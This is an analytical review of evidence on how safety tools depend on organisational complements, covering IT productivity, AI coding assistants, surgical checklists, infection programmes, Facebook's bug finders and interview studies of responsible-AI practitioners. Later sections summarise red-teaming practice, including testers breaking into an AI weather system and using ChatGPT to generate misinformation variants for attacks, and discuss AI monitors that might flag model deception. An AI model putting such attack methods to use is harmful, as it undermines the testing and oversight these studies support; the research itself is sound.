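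Whole systems may work better than their parts suggest, but comparing whole systems can also be an easier test to pass. If ten practices each add 1% to output and never interact, a firm with all ten will still outperform a firm with two. Some system studies provide stronger evidence that practices interact. In a study of steel finishing lines by Ichniowski, Shaw and Prennushi, adding some practices to an existing set could reduce performance, and only the full system brought the full benefit.

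The evidence for complementarity is weakest for policies, practices, structures and processes, the complements that matter most for safety tools. Of the 19 studies of individual elements that included one of these, only five found complementarity throughout. Studies found it more often for knowledge and technology, especially when firms combined them with a different kind of resource. Two similar resources often added little to each other, and in one case, skill in research and development and expertise in patent law were substitutes.

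### The productivity J-curve

A firm that is building complements may look less productive than one that has not started. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit of output a year. It buys computers, and ten workers spend the next two years redesigning jobs and training colleagues. Measured output falls to 90 units a year. The ten then return to production and each of the 100 workers produces 1.2 units a year, so output rises to 120. A plot of output over time is roughly J-shaped, dipping and then rising above its starting point.

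The dip is partly a matter of accounting, because the ten workers were producing a better way of working, which no statistic counted as output. A researcher who studied the firm in its first year would conclude that computers had cut productivity by 10%. Statistical studies and surveys of executives suggested that investments in information technology might take two to five years to have an effect. The gap that Aral and colleagues found between purchase and use is consistent with such a delay but does not show a dip.

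Reorganisation can also go wrong. Brynjolfsson, Renshaw and Van Alstyne (1997) studied a manufacturer moving to computer-intensive production and found dozens of complementarities, along with several mistakes, reversals and abandoned attempts to introduce only part of the new system. Once the system worked, the firm painted its factory windows black so that competitors could not copy it.

The J-curve argument is easy to misuse once a firm has spent the money, because its defenders can describe every disappointing year as the bottom of the curve. The argument is testable only if somebody says in advance how long the dip should last and which complements the firm is building in the meantime.

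### AI coding tools

The best recent evidence on AI at work comes from software development, and it mostly follows individual developers instead of whole firms. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined randomised trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Across 4,867 developers, those with access to an assistant that suggests code completed about 26% more tasks, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points. Random assignment prevents unobserved differences in management quality from biasing the estimated effect of the tool. But the researchers did not randomly assign any organisational complement, so the trials cannot show what an organisation must change to get more from the tool.

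Less experienced developers gained more, which suggests that the assistant partly substitutes for experience, whereas the older studies found that computers and skilled staff were complements. The choice of measure matters here, as it did in the chain model. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found that automatic code completion raised activity by 85% among the least active quarter of developers and by 21% among the most active. But the least active had averaged 0.9 commits (saved sets of changes to a program) a week, so they gained less than one a week, while the most active had averaged 24.4 and gained about five.

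Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform where people store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been active on the same date a year earlier, and compared how their work changed. Code completion raised the number of commits by about 40%. Adding agents that write code under supervision brought the total increase to about 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. Projects increased by only 50%, and releases (finished versions of a program) by 30%.

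The gains also shrank from stage to stage for individual kinds of tool. Supervised agents raised lines of code by 741%, commits by 109%, proposals for colleagues to review by 65% and releases by 20%. Some of the drop between lines of code and commits may be an artefact, because coding agents are known to write wordy code, but wordiness can't easily explain why releases rose so much less than commits.

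People also tend to adopt tools when they are about to be busy, which could exaggerate all these effects. To check this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits. Adopting Docker, a tool for packaging software, was associated with a lasting rise of about 23%, far below the 109% for supervised agents but not negligible.

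They explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the stage before it with human effort, such as review. If AI multiplies the output of the earlier stage by A and human effort stays the same, the output of the next stage grows by a factor of

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ is the percentage by which a stage's output rises when the input from the previous stage rises by 1%, measured before AI arrives. The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how easily that input can replace human effort, and a value below 1 means it does so poorly. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If θ is 0.5 (an invented value), doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 21%, and an unlimited amount raises it by only 26%.

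This fits the idea that human review is a bottleneck but doesn't test it directly, because σ was estimated by fitting the model to the way the gains shrink, not by comparing teams with many reviewers to teams with few. Developers may also have started extra projects that were never worth releasing. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps rose across four large app marketplaces overall, though hardly at all on one of them, and that total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase. They cannot tell whether the additional apps were poor or users had not yet found them.

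Their data also contain some evidence that the tool itself matters. Among people who adopted the coding agent Claude Code soon after its release, the gain in commits fell, levelled off, and then rose sharply when Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. There was no such rise among early users of code completion in 2022, whose underlying model did not change during the study. They conclude that better models, more than practice with the tool, caused the growing gains. Results from one generation of tools may therefore be a poor guide to the effects of the next. This applies to a randomised trial they cite, by Becker and colleagues (2025), in which AI tools made experienced developers 19% less productive.

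### What carries over to safety tools

Safety researchers could use the performance test almost unchanged to compare developers that reliably escalate findings with developers that do not, but there are few developers to compare. Bresnahan and his co-authors had about 400 firms and standard errors of around 2 percentage points. If standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of firms, a study of the 12 developers whose safety frameworks Stelling and colleagues scored would have standard errors of 11 or 12 points. That is more than the largest difference between any two groups of firms in the table above, which is about 9 points. Researchers would probably learn more by following many individual findings inside each developer.

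Safety researchers would also have to change the usual regression so that it counts hazards. Most of these studies analyse the logarithm of output, which amounts to comparing percentage changes, and the chain model shows no complementarity on that measure.

The particular practices in these studies are a poor guide to AI safety work. Decentralisation seems to have helped firms profit from computers, but an evaluation might become more useful either by letting an engineer stop a training run without asking anyone, which decentralises authority, or by giving an executive a veto over every release, which centralises it. Data on self-managing teams in the 1990s cannot show which would work. The more general finding, that people who can interpret information become more valuable as information becomes easier to get, applies more readily to a team that receives more alerts than it can read.

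The studies described here measure output, productivity, competitive advantage, share prices or the amount of software that developers write and release. Their largest gap is that none measures harm avoided, which can conflict with these outcomes. A firm that ignores a correct warning and releases a product on time will have higher output that year than if it had delayed, and the harm to users may never enter its accounts.

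## Trials of safety tools in hospitals and software companies

Hospitals count deaths and infections, and software companies count bugs, so researchers in both fields can measure whether a tool reduced harm or defects. The tools are also fairly similar to AI safety tools. A surgical checklist is meant to reveal problems while the team can still correct them. A static analyser, which searches a program for bugs without running it, gives a person a warning to act on or ignore.

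### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items. The surgical team confirms them aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports a test of the checklist in eight hospitals, four in rich countries and four in poorer ones. The researchers followed 3,733 patients before introducing the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. Deaths in hospital within 30 days of surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and major complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. Falls this large would rarely occur by chance in samples of this size.

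Every hospital in the study had a local project leader and the support of its management. The researchers told each leader where the hospital's care had fallen short, and staff received lectures, written materials or direct guidance. The study therefore measured the checklist together with several possible complements, and cannot show what the checklist would have done without them. All of this was inexpensive, and each hospital introduced the checklist in a month or less. All of them already had the antibiotics and oxygen monitors that the checklist calls for, but used them inconsistently.

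Haynes and colleagues also recorded which of six safety measures each patient received, such as antibiotics within the hour before the incision. The table compares the two hospitals where the share of patients receiving all six rose most with two where it hardly changed.

| Hospital | All six measures, before and after | Complications, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.6% → 55.3% | 7.8% → 6.3% |
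| 8 | 0.0% → 51.7% | 6.1% → 3.6% |
| 1 | 94.1% → 94.2% | 11.6% → 7.0% |
| 5 | 0.0% → 0.0% | 21.4% → 5.5% |

Hospital 5 still missed at least one measure for every patient, but the share of its patients who received antibiotics correctly rose from 30% to 96%, and the rate of surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. Most of the improvement there may have come from a single item on the checklist. If hospitals are weighted by number of patients, hospital 5 accounts for more than a third of the overall fall in complications, although the overall improvement remained statistically significant when Haynes and colleagues left out any one hospital.

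The result at Hospital 1 is harder to explain, because complications fell even though the hospital was already taking nearly all the measures. The checklist also required teams to introduce themselves and discuss the operation beforehand, which none of the eight hospitals had done as a formal routine. That may have helped, but the researchers could not measure how faithfully teams did it. Staff may also have been more careful because they knew about the study. The results were similar whether or not a data collector was in the room, but this only partly addresses the concern, since staff knew about the study either way.

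Ontario then required its hospitals to adopt surgical checklists. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) asked every acute-care hospital in the province when it had done so, and used administrative records to compare the three months before adoption with the three months after. The 101 hospitals in their sample performed 109,341 operations before adoption and 106,370 after. The risk of death in hospital or within 30 days of surgery went from 0.71% to 0.65%, which was not statistically significant, and the risk of complications went from 3.86% to 3.82%. A separate analysis of about 29,000 operations on children in Ontario also found no improvement, with complications at 4.08% before and 4.12% after.

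### Why Ontario's result was different

One explanation is that Ontario's hospitals officially adopted the checklist but did not use it properly. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health, who wrote an editorial accompanying the Ontario study, doubted that teams were using the checklist as often as hospitals reported (The Hospitalist, *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*). The date a hospital adopted the checklist does not show whether its surgeons stopped to discuss each operation. However, outcomes improved at the eight hospitals in the first study even though only 57% of their patients received all six safety measures after the checklist was introduced. Blaming poor implementation is also too easy if nobody measured implementation beforehand.

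A programme in South Carolina provided a better test of this explanation. Hospitals there could volunteer for several years of help with the checklist, including coaching and team training. In 2017, some of the researchers from the eight-hospital study reported that the death rate within 30 days of inpatient surgery fell from 3.38% in 2010 to 2.84% in 2013 in the 14 hospitals that completed the programme. In the state's other 44 hospitals, it rose from 3.50% to 3.71%. Death rates in the two groups had followed similar trends before the programme began, so a statewide trend cannot explain the difference.

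But the 14 hospitals chose to join and finished the programme, so good management that researchers didn't observe could bias the results, as it could in the studies of computers. Similar earlier trends make this less likely but don't rule it out. Coaching has not always worked. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 checklist studies, includes an American study of 6,935 patients in which staff received team training, monitoring and coaching. The death rate was 0.9% before and 1.0% after. Infections after bowel surgery halved, but those after four other kinds of surgery rose, though not significantly, so the halving may be partly luck.

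Another explanation is that the first study exaggerated the benefit because it had no comparison group. If surgery was getting safer anyway, a before-and-after comparison would attribute that improvement to the checklist. Haynes and colleagues replied that their study lasted less than a year and that a large group of American hospitals had seen no substantial change in 2007. The Ontario study was also a before-and-after study, so a general improvement would have made the checklist look more effective there too. Such improvement could explain the gap between the two results only if surgery had improved much faster in the eight hospitals than in Ontario, for reasons unrelated to the checklist. That is possible in hospitals that had volunteered for a safety project, but nobody has shown that it happened.

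The results of the two studies are also closer than they appear from the headline figures. In the four rich-country hospitals of the first study, deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which was not statistically significant. Most of the evidence on deaths came from hospitals in poorer countries, which began with a death rate of 2.1% and had more room to improve. Complications did fall significantly in the rich-country hospitals, from 10.3% to 7.1%. Trained data collectors looked for those complications, whereas the Ontario study relied on administrative records, which may have missed many.

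The last explanation is that the Ontario study was too small to detect a real benefit. With over 100,000 operations in each period, it would almost certainly have detected a halving of deaths. By a rough calculation, it had an 80% chance of detecting a fall of about 14%, but it could easily have missed a smaller one. Its results are compatible with anything from a fall in deaths of nearly a fifth to a slight rise. If the observed fall was real, it amounts to about 64 fewer deaths in three months, which would be a large benefit from a one-page checklist. Sample size can't explain the result for complications, because the study was large enough to rule out a fall close to the 36% in the first study.

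So the checklist probably had a much smaller effect in Ontario than in the eight hospitals. Low statistical power explains only why we can't tell whether it saved a modest number of lives in Ontario. The effect may have been smaller because staff used the checklist poorly, because Ontario's hospitals were already safer, or because their records of complications were less complete. The studies don't show how much each of these contributed.

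### Infections in intensive care

A central line is a tube that doctors insert into a large vein, and bacteria that enter along it can cause a dangerous blood infection. In 2004, Peter Pronovost and his colleagues began the Keystone project to prevent these infections in 103 intensive care units across 67 Michigan hospitals. The project asked doctors to wash their hands, clean the patient's skin with the disinfectant chlorhexidine, use full sterile drapes, choose a safer vein where possible and remove lines that were no longer needed. A checklist summarised these steps, and the project also included workshops, regular calls between units, feedback on infection rates and methods for changing a unit's culture.

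The mean infection rate fell from 7.7 per 1,000 catheter-days (days on which a patient has a line in place) to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. The original study had no comparison group, but later research supports a real effect. *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) cites a trial outside Michigan that assigned hospitals to the programme at random. Infections fell faster in the hospitals that used it than expected from the general trend.

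The general trend matters because a large fall can occur without a programme. Suppose infections are falling by 10% every quarter in all hospitals. A programme that does nothing will then appear to have cut them by 34% in a year. To measure the programme's effect, researchers need to compare the hospitals that had it with others that did not over the same period. AI developers would find this even harder than hospitals, because they replace their models and safeguards so often. If a developer installs a new monitoring tool in January and has fewer incidents by June, the cause may be the model it released in March.

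Matching Michigan, England's attempt to repeat the Michigan result, ran from 2009 to 2011 and covered nearly all the country's intensive care units. The units joined in stages, and researchers compared those already in the programme with those still waiting. In adult units, the infection rate fell from 3.7 to 1.48 per 1,000 catheter-days, a drop of 60%. In a simple before-and-after study, this drop would have looked like strong evidence that the programme worked.

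The staggered start gave reason to doubt that the programme caused the fall. If it had, units still waiting should have joined with the old, high rate, but each new group joined with a rate close to the one the previous group had reached after training. The decline did not speed up after training either. Infections that patients acquired before reaching intensive care, which the programme did not target, fell at about the same pace as those acquired inside it.

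The programme may still have helped. Its materials were on a public website from the start, so waiting units could use them early, and some may have tried harder because they knew their turn was coming. The units also counted their own infections, which makes small differences unreliable. The evaluation shows that something other than formal membership could produce the same improvement, and earlier national campaigns are the obvious candidate. Nearly all the technical steps had been government policy since 2007, so those campaigns partly substituted for the programme. English units also began with less than half of Michigan's infection rate.

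To find out what happened in practice, Dixon-Woods and colleagues spent about 910 hours observing 19 units, including 17 in the programme, and interviewed 98 staff. Staff in one unit credited the programme with transforming their care, staff in five said it had strengthened work already under way, and staff in the other 11 thought it had changed little. These categories rest mainly on what staff believed had influenced them, not on measured infection rates, and most visits showed a unit at only one point in time. One of the paper's four authors had been the programme's senior clinical lead, though the findings are not very favourable to the programme.

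In the transformed unit, the programme's data showed a high infection rate, which surprised the staff. A young consultant and his colleagues then asked senior nurses to watch doctors insert lines and to interrupt if they saw a mistake, which gave the nurses a decision right they had lacked. The consultants submitted to the same rule so that junior doctors could see it applied to everybody. In another unit, a junior doctor described inserting lines with only a pair of gloves because one consultant did it that way. The junior doctor knew the right procedure but had no safe way to insist on it.

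Some units dismissed a high infection rate as bad data instead of acting on it. Others took a low rate as proof that nothing needed to change, even when they had not counted infections carefully enough to know. An AI developer could make either mistake with an evaluation, and would then feel more comfortable without having made anything safer.

Many units also did not use the checklist as intended. Only eight of the 17 understood that someone should go through it while the doctor inserted the line, and only two did this consistently. Some treated it as a form for later audit, when it could no longer stop a mistake. Yet most units followed most of the recommended hygiene practices, and almost two-thirds of units in the programme reported no infections in any given month. Units could adopt these practices, and benefit from them, without the checklist or the programme.

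### The same bug finder, delivered in two ways

The hospital programmes changed many things at once, and the checklist studies compared different hospitals. Engineers at Facebook came much closer to changing only how a tool's findings reached people. Their static analyser, Infer, looks for errors such as a program trying to use a value that does not exist, which can crash an app.

Facebook's engineers first ran Infer every night on all of the company's Android code. They checked the list of reports by hand, chose 20 to 30 and assigned each to the developer who seemed best placed to fix the bug. The developers fixed almost none of these bugs. The engineers had worked to keep the false alarm rate below 20%, by their own estimate, so most of the reports were probably correct.

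They then ran Infer whenever a developer submitted a change to the code, and it posted its warnings as comments in the tool where colleagues review changes before they join the main program. Developers fixed over 70% of the reported problems, although the analysis and its rate of false alarms were the same as before. If developers had been willing to fix 70% of the reports on the original list, the chance of their fixing two or fewer out of 20 would have been less than one in a million.

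Developers gave two reasons. First, a report from the nightly list made them put aside other work and remember how some older code worked, whereas during code review they already had the relevant code in mind. Second, the list often reached the wrong person, since whoever wrote the faulty code might have moved to other work or left the company. When a warning is about a change somebody has just made, it is clear who should handle it.

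The Facebook result is unusually clear evidence of complementarity because the difference cannot come from a better analyser or a more capable company. When a hospital adopts a checklist and its patients do better, the effects of the checklist, the training and the extra attention are hard to separate. The Facebook result also fits the formal definition of complements. Delivering warnings during review has no value without a tool to produce them, and the same analyser added almost no fixes when its reports came as a list but a great many when they came during review. In the chain model, detection was unchanged and action rose from near zero to 0.7.

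However, the mix of bugs that developers saw also changed. The nightly list covered all existing code, while review comments normally covered only problems that a new change would introduce. Old bugs may have survived because they rarely caused trouble, and changing old code can break something else. Some of the jump from near zero to 70% may therefore reflect which bugs developers saw, rather than when they saw them. The engineers did not assign reports to the two methods at random, and the account comes from the people who built the tool.

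Fix rate also doesn't measure how much harm a tool prevents. A later addition to Infer, which looks for errors that occur when parts of a program run at the same time, had a lower fix rate of about 50%. Developers still valued it highly because those errors are very hard to find by other means. A team that judged its tools only by fix rate might drop the more useful one.

Facebook's experience with a second analyser, Zoncolan, suggests that a list can work if it goes to the right people. Zoncolan looks for security and privacy flaws on the company's servers. Security engineers search its full list, decide which reports matter, and send each one to the responsible team with advice on how to fix it. Over six months, they found 122 severe flaws this way, compared with 211 caught during code review. A specialist whose job is to read the reports can therefore partly substitute for prompt delivery.

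### Timing, ownership and training

The evidence is strongest for timing. Infer became useful when its warnings arrived before developers had moved on, and the surgical checklist makes a team pause while a missing antibiotic is still easy to give. In the English units, a checklist filled in after an insertion could at best improve the next one. This suggests that AI developers should deliver findings while engineers are still working on the model and can easily change it. An evaluation that finishes the day before release comes too late, in roughly the same way as Infer's nightly list. If staff at AI developers ignore alerts, it is worth checking when the alerts arrive before concluding that the staff don't care.

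The evidence on ownership comes from both fields but is less clear. At Facebook, timing and ownership improved together, because a warning during review reaches the right person at the right time. Zoncolan helps separate the two a little, since its list went to people who were responsible for security but were not working on the code at the time. In the English units, ownership meant that senior doctors and nurses accepted infections as their own problem. Many saw a programme led by a government agency as an imposition, even though respected clinicians were running it. Outside evaluators of AI models could meet the same resistance, even if their tests are good.

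The evidence for training is weaker than its popularity suggests. In England, 179 of the 223 intensive care units attended both training days, and attendance was not detectably associated with infection rates. It was associated with more complete data, but perhaps only because conscientious units were more likely both to attend and to record data carefully. Coaching may have helped South Carolina's hospitals, but the programme's other elements and the hospitals' own determination could also explain the result. Facebook's engineers raised the fix rate without teaching developers anything new about bugs.

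A tool can also have a large effect with few complements. Hospital 5 in the checklist study had a large, simple gap in its use of antibiotics, and closing it coincided with a fall of about three-quarters in complications. Some infection specialists argue that chlorhexidine and full sterile drapes alone reduce central-line infections about as much as the entire Michigan programme. In both cases the action is obvious, and the person at the bedside can take it without asking anyone. An AI monitor that warns an engineer that a logging setting is switched off would be similar, but a test result that could mean either deception or a broken log would need someone to interpret it first.

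AI developers could copy Facebook's comparison and fix its main weakness. They could send a random half of their monitoring alerts straight to the engineer responsible for the model or agent, and put the other half on a weekly list. After a month, reviewers who did not know which route each alert had taken could count how many real problems staff had fixed. The experiment would have to exclude alerts about serious dangers, since those should not wait a week.

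## Interviews and surveys of people who use responsible-AI tools

Most research on how AI companies use their testing tools relies on asking the people who work there, whereas hospitals can count infections and Facebook could count fixed bugs. Companies use the term "responsible AI" for work on fairness, privacy, explainability and safety. Tools for this work include checklists, documentation templates and software that compares a model's results for different groups of people.

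*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. Of these, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys, 26 used workshops, and only two ran controlled experiments. The studies can therefore explain why people ignore a test result, but can rarely show how much difference a tool made. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft, which makes one of the fairness toolkits, and all nine had published studies of the kind it reviews.

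### Early studies of misread tools

In 2020, Kaur and others studied data scientists who used interpretability tools. Deng and colleagues recount that these data scientists trusted charts they did not fully understand, and wrongly used them to explain away suspicious behaviour in a model when the tools should have helped them find a fault.

A 2022 study led by Wesley Deng, who also led the later review, found similar problems with fairness toolkits. *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (2025) reports that the researchers interviewed 11 machine-learning practitioners. Some participants tried to prevent bias against women by deleting sex from the data. This often fails because other details, such as work history, can reveal a person's sex. Deleting sex also makes bias harder to detect, because comparing results for men and women requires knowing each person's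 sex.

Practitioners in several studies did not understand the difference between common measures of fairness. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a loan, 60 of the men and 30 of the women would repay it, and a model approves exactly those 90 people. Equal opportunity compares approval rates among applicants who would repay. Both rates are 100%, so the model looks fair. Disparate impact compares approval rates among all applicants, and here the model looks unfair because it approves women at half the rate of men. A toolkit can calculate both numbers, but somebody has to decide which one matters for the loan. In 2023, Balayn and others found that many practitioners ran every measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some and used those to claim that the model was fair.

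Wong, Madaio and Merrill argued in 2023 that toolkits assume the work is technical and leave out the organisational part. Also in 2023, Ali and others studied that part by looking at ethics staff who lacked authority. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) summarises the three obstacles that Ali's team identified: product launches took priority over ethics, metrics-driven companies wanted numbers for things that are hard to quantify, and reorganisations broke up working relationships and erased what teams had learned. Under these conditions, employees who raised concerns took a personal risk.

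In 2024, Berman, Goyal and Madaio pointed out that people rarely test whether responsible-AI tools have an effect. Only two of the 161 studies were experiments, which suggests that this was still true a year later.

### Wider adoption and the same complaints

Before 2022, many practitioners had never heard of the fairness and interpretability toolkits that researchers showed them. Deng and colleagues report that since 2023, practitioners have increasingly used these toolkits in their daily work and adapted them to their own products. Fairness testing used to depend on individual enthusiasts, and one early study traced it to "water cooler conversations", but many companies now have set procedures and specialist staff for it. One reviewed study interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they felt that the industry had come to take AI ethics more seriously. This is better evidence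 of change than a comparison of two different groups, although it still rests on the practitioners' impressions.

The complaints have changed much less. More than 120 of the 161 papers report that practitioners lack the knowledge or training they need, and more than 120 report that companies prioritise other AI development. If a shortage of tools had been the main obstacle, these complaints should have faded as the tools spread. However, the number of papers that mention a problem does not show how severe it is, and researchers who ask about obstacles will usually hear about some. The work has also become harder, because it is less clear what a fair output is when a model can write almost anything.

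*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) concludes that practitioners' resistance to responsible-AI tools was a more pressing problem than the tools' design. The researchers had set out to improve the templates, checklists and audits at a technology organisation. In 2023, they sat in on three governance meetings, eight project meetings and four working sessions, and interviewed two supporters of the process and three data scientists. They studied only one organisation, but they watched people work as well as interviewing them, and their conclusion went against their original plan.

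Some companies have formal routes for passing on findings. *Who Does What in AI Auditing* (2026) includes four practitioners who worked at or with the same e-commerce platform. One of them, a compliance lead, tracks findings through a governance platform, tickets and quarterly reports, and a colleague classifies the severity of each reported failure. As with Facebook's nightly list, tickets and reports can show that somebody passed a finding on, but not that anyone fixed the problem.

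### Testing just before release

Red teaming means trying to make a system fail or produce harmful output. Ren and colleagues interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it, at technology companies, outsourcing firms and universities, and on government projects. Most were young, and more than half had less than a year of experience. Eleven described red teaming that began only after the software had been built, and four described it starting just before release. Fixing a serious flaw at that stage means expensive rework and a delay.

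One tester said his boss hinted on the fifth day of an exercise that the testers should let the defending team win, to avoid trouble later. Another said his team broke into an AI weather-prediction system and paused the sensors that fed it. Managers were furious and ordered the attacks to stop. The features the attack relied on were then switched off, but the defenders had no way to repair the underlying flaw.

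In the second case, the test found a real fault and the result reached people with authority, but the fault remained. We would expect cases like this if organisations are the bottleneck. The accounts come only from the testers, though, and the managers might have described the same events differently.

The interviews also contain evidence that automated testing tools are weak, a problem that companies would not solve by giving testers more authority. Eleven of 15 red teamers had high hopes for such tools but would not rely on the ones available, which they called inaccurate or unsuited to their needs.

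Benchmarks are standardised sets of test questions with a scoring method. For *More than Marketing* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks, or decided against using them, in research, policy and product development. A low score could stop a company from deploying a model, but a high score did not guarantee deployment. People working on products and policy often found benchmarks inadequate for important decisions, including some benchmarks that their own organisations had built.

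Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks, four in industry and one in academia, between November 2025 and January 2026. The developers often did not know whether anyone used the benchmarks they had published. Those in industry said their companies based important decisions on internal red teaming, records of product use, and user feedback.

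One of the five complained that nothing clearly follows from a good or bad score, except that a company can say its product is fine. This is an organisational problem, and a threshold with a stated consequence would help. Another had built a mental-health benchmark and found that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on which answers were harmful. A threshold cannot solve this, because the experts would disagree about whether the model had crossed it.

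### Safety staff at frontier developers

None of these recent studies identifies its participants as safety staff at a frontier developer (a company that trains the most advanced models). Outsiders have limited access to such workplaces. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) interviewed 22 AI practitioners, including students and a postdoctoral researcher, partly because this kind of work is difficult to observe on site. These participants can explain how people design attacks on a model, but doctoral students usually don't work on a product whose launch their findings could delay.

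Public documents and leaks provide only some of the missing evidence. Stelling and colleagues scored only written policies. AIWI, a whistleblower initiative, counted 16 cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders at AI companies raised safety concerns anonymously through journalists. This count does not measure how often internal escalation fails, because employees whose warnings led to a fix have little reason to call a journalist, and those who fear exposure may stay silent.

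A confidential survey of every safety employee at a developer would be more informative. It could ask about the last serious finding each person reported, including who received it, how long they took to reply and what changed. Questions about specific events would also avoid the ambiguity of the word "safety". *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) asked people who build software on top of AI models about AI safety, and respondents talked about hallucinations (false statements by a model), privacy leaks, bias and unreliable software. A company could truthfully report strong "AI safety" in this sense without having tested for the dangers that frontier developers worry about.

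### Surveys of governance and performance

Business researchers have used larger surveys to ask whether responsible AI gives firms an advantage, the outcome that the resource-based view tries to explain. *From Responsible AI Governance to Competitive Performance* (Papagiannidis et al., 2022) studied 144 Nordic firms and found that governance improved how they acquire and distribute knowledge, which in turn improved their competitive performance.

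They used a statistical method called partial least squares structural equation modelling. Researchers first combine the answers to several questions into one score for each concept, such as governance, knowledge management or performance. The model then estimates how strongly the scores are linked. Let a be the link from governance to knowledge management, and b the link from knowledge management to performance when governance is held constant. The indirect effect is

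indirect effect = a × b.

With invented values of 0.5 for a and 0.4 for b, a firm whose governance score was one standard deviation higher would have a performance score 0.2 standard deviations higher by this route.

This result does not show that governance and knowledge management are complements. An indirect effect means that governance improves knowledge management, whereas complementarity would mean that governance does more for firms that already manage knowledge well. The survey comes closer to showing that governance and strategy are complements, because its results suggest that governance improves knowledge management when governance fits the firm's goals.

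Self-report bias is a more basic problem. When one manager answers every question about a firm, an optimistic manager may rate its governance, knowledge management and performance more highly than a pessimistic colleague would. Suppose the three are actually unrelated, but managers' general optimism accounts for 30% of the variation in each score. Any two scores will then have a correlation of 0.3. The model will estimate a, the effect of governance on knowledge management, at about 0.30 and b, the effect of knowledge management on performance, at about 0.23. A sample of 144 firms will usually be large enough to make both statistically significant, so the researchers would find an indirect effect of governance on performance where none exists.

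Even honest and accurate answers would not establish the direction of cause and effect. Governance may improve knowledge management, which then improves performance. Or successful firms may have more money for knowledge management, which then makes governance easier to set up. If each factor affects only the next one in the chain, both explanations predict the same correlations, so researchers cannot tell them apart using a survey taken at one time.

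Researchers can reduce self-report bias by taking the outcome from another source. The American study of computers and workplace organisation from the 1990s did something similar when it matched managers' answers to separate records of equipment. *Responsible artificial intelligence attention and firm innovation* (Xiong, Xu, Ji and co-authors, 2026) used a dictionary of 480 words instead of a questionnaire to measure how much executives of large American companies discussed responsible AI in calls with investors between 2011 and 2021, and compared this with the companies' patents. Across 2,670 firm-years (a firm-year is one firm observed for one year), more attention to responsible AI predicted more patents and more influential ones.

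Patents do not depend on a manager's mood, so this design removes one source of bias. But executives choose what to tell investors, and a company can talk about responsible AI without doing much about it. Xiong and colleagues also tested one possible organisational complement, having a chief technology officer, and found that it did not strengthen the link. Like the studies of computers, this study and the Nordic survey did not measure harm avoided.

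### Can a company install a safety culture?

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that an organisation cannot install safety the way it installs software. (AUC, or "area under the curve", is a common score for model performance.) They draw on systems safety, a branch of engineering that studies accidents in large organisations. In this view, safety depends on how people, machines and incentives interact, so an accident can happen even when every part works as intended. A benchmark measures one part, and whether it makes anyone safer depends on what the organisation does with the score.

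They apply the same reasoning to culture, which they describe as the shared habits and power relations that determine which actions people regard as legitimate. Introducing training, documents or an official critic does not by itself reduce a company's risk by a predictable amount. Experiments on teams have found that appointing a devil's advocate has limited effects when colleagues know the disagreement is a formality. Even real disagreement may not prevent harm. Engineers repeatedly warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger in the cold before it exploded in 1986, but they had no power to stop the launch.

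Silicon Valley Bank is an example of an organisation that had a working tool. Its risk department ran a test showing that the bank's bonds were vulnerable to a rise in interest rates, and then changed the assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, which set off the run that destroyed it.

These cases show that a correct warning can fail, but not how often this happens. Kroll and colleagues draw mostly on disasters, and many organisations with rushed staff and timid managers never have one. The claim that culture has no predictable effect is also somewhat stronger than the hospital evidence supports. The Michigan infection programme, which tried to change units' culture, reduced infections in a randomised trial elsewhere, though the effect of a similar programme in England was much less clear. A cultural programme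 may therefore work on average even if its effect in any one organisation is hard to predict.

The opposing view is that better tools can reduce the need for skilled staff and strong cultures. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), which reports on a workshop process with more than 45 experts, describes lowering the barriers to using safety tools as a "powerful lever". Many tools do the same job or don't work together, so developers spend extra time and money. Companies that sell access to closed models often build in filters, which give a small firm some protection without hiring a specialist. François and colleagues accept that safety is at least as much a property of the whole system as of the model, but conclude that developers need better tools throughout the system.

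In the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, practitioners praised toolkits because they no longer had to build every test from scratch. One Chinese red teamer used ChatGPT to rewrite examples of misinformation into many versions, which gave a small team far more material for its attacks. But a tool that makes a test easier to run does not necessarily make the result easier to understand. Some practitioners calculated every fairness measure in a toolkit and still did not know which ones mattered. Several of the reviewed studies recommend that toolkits explain what each measure means and when to use it.

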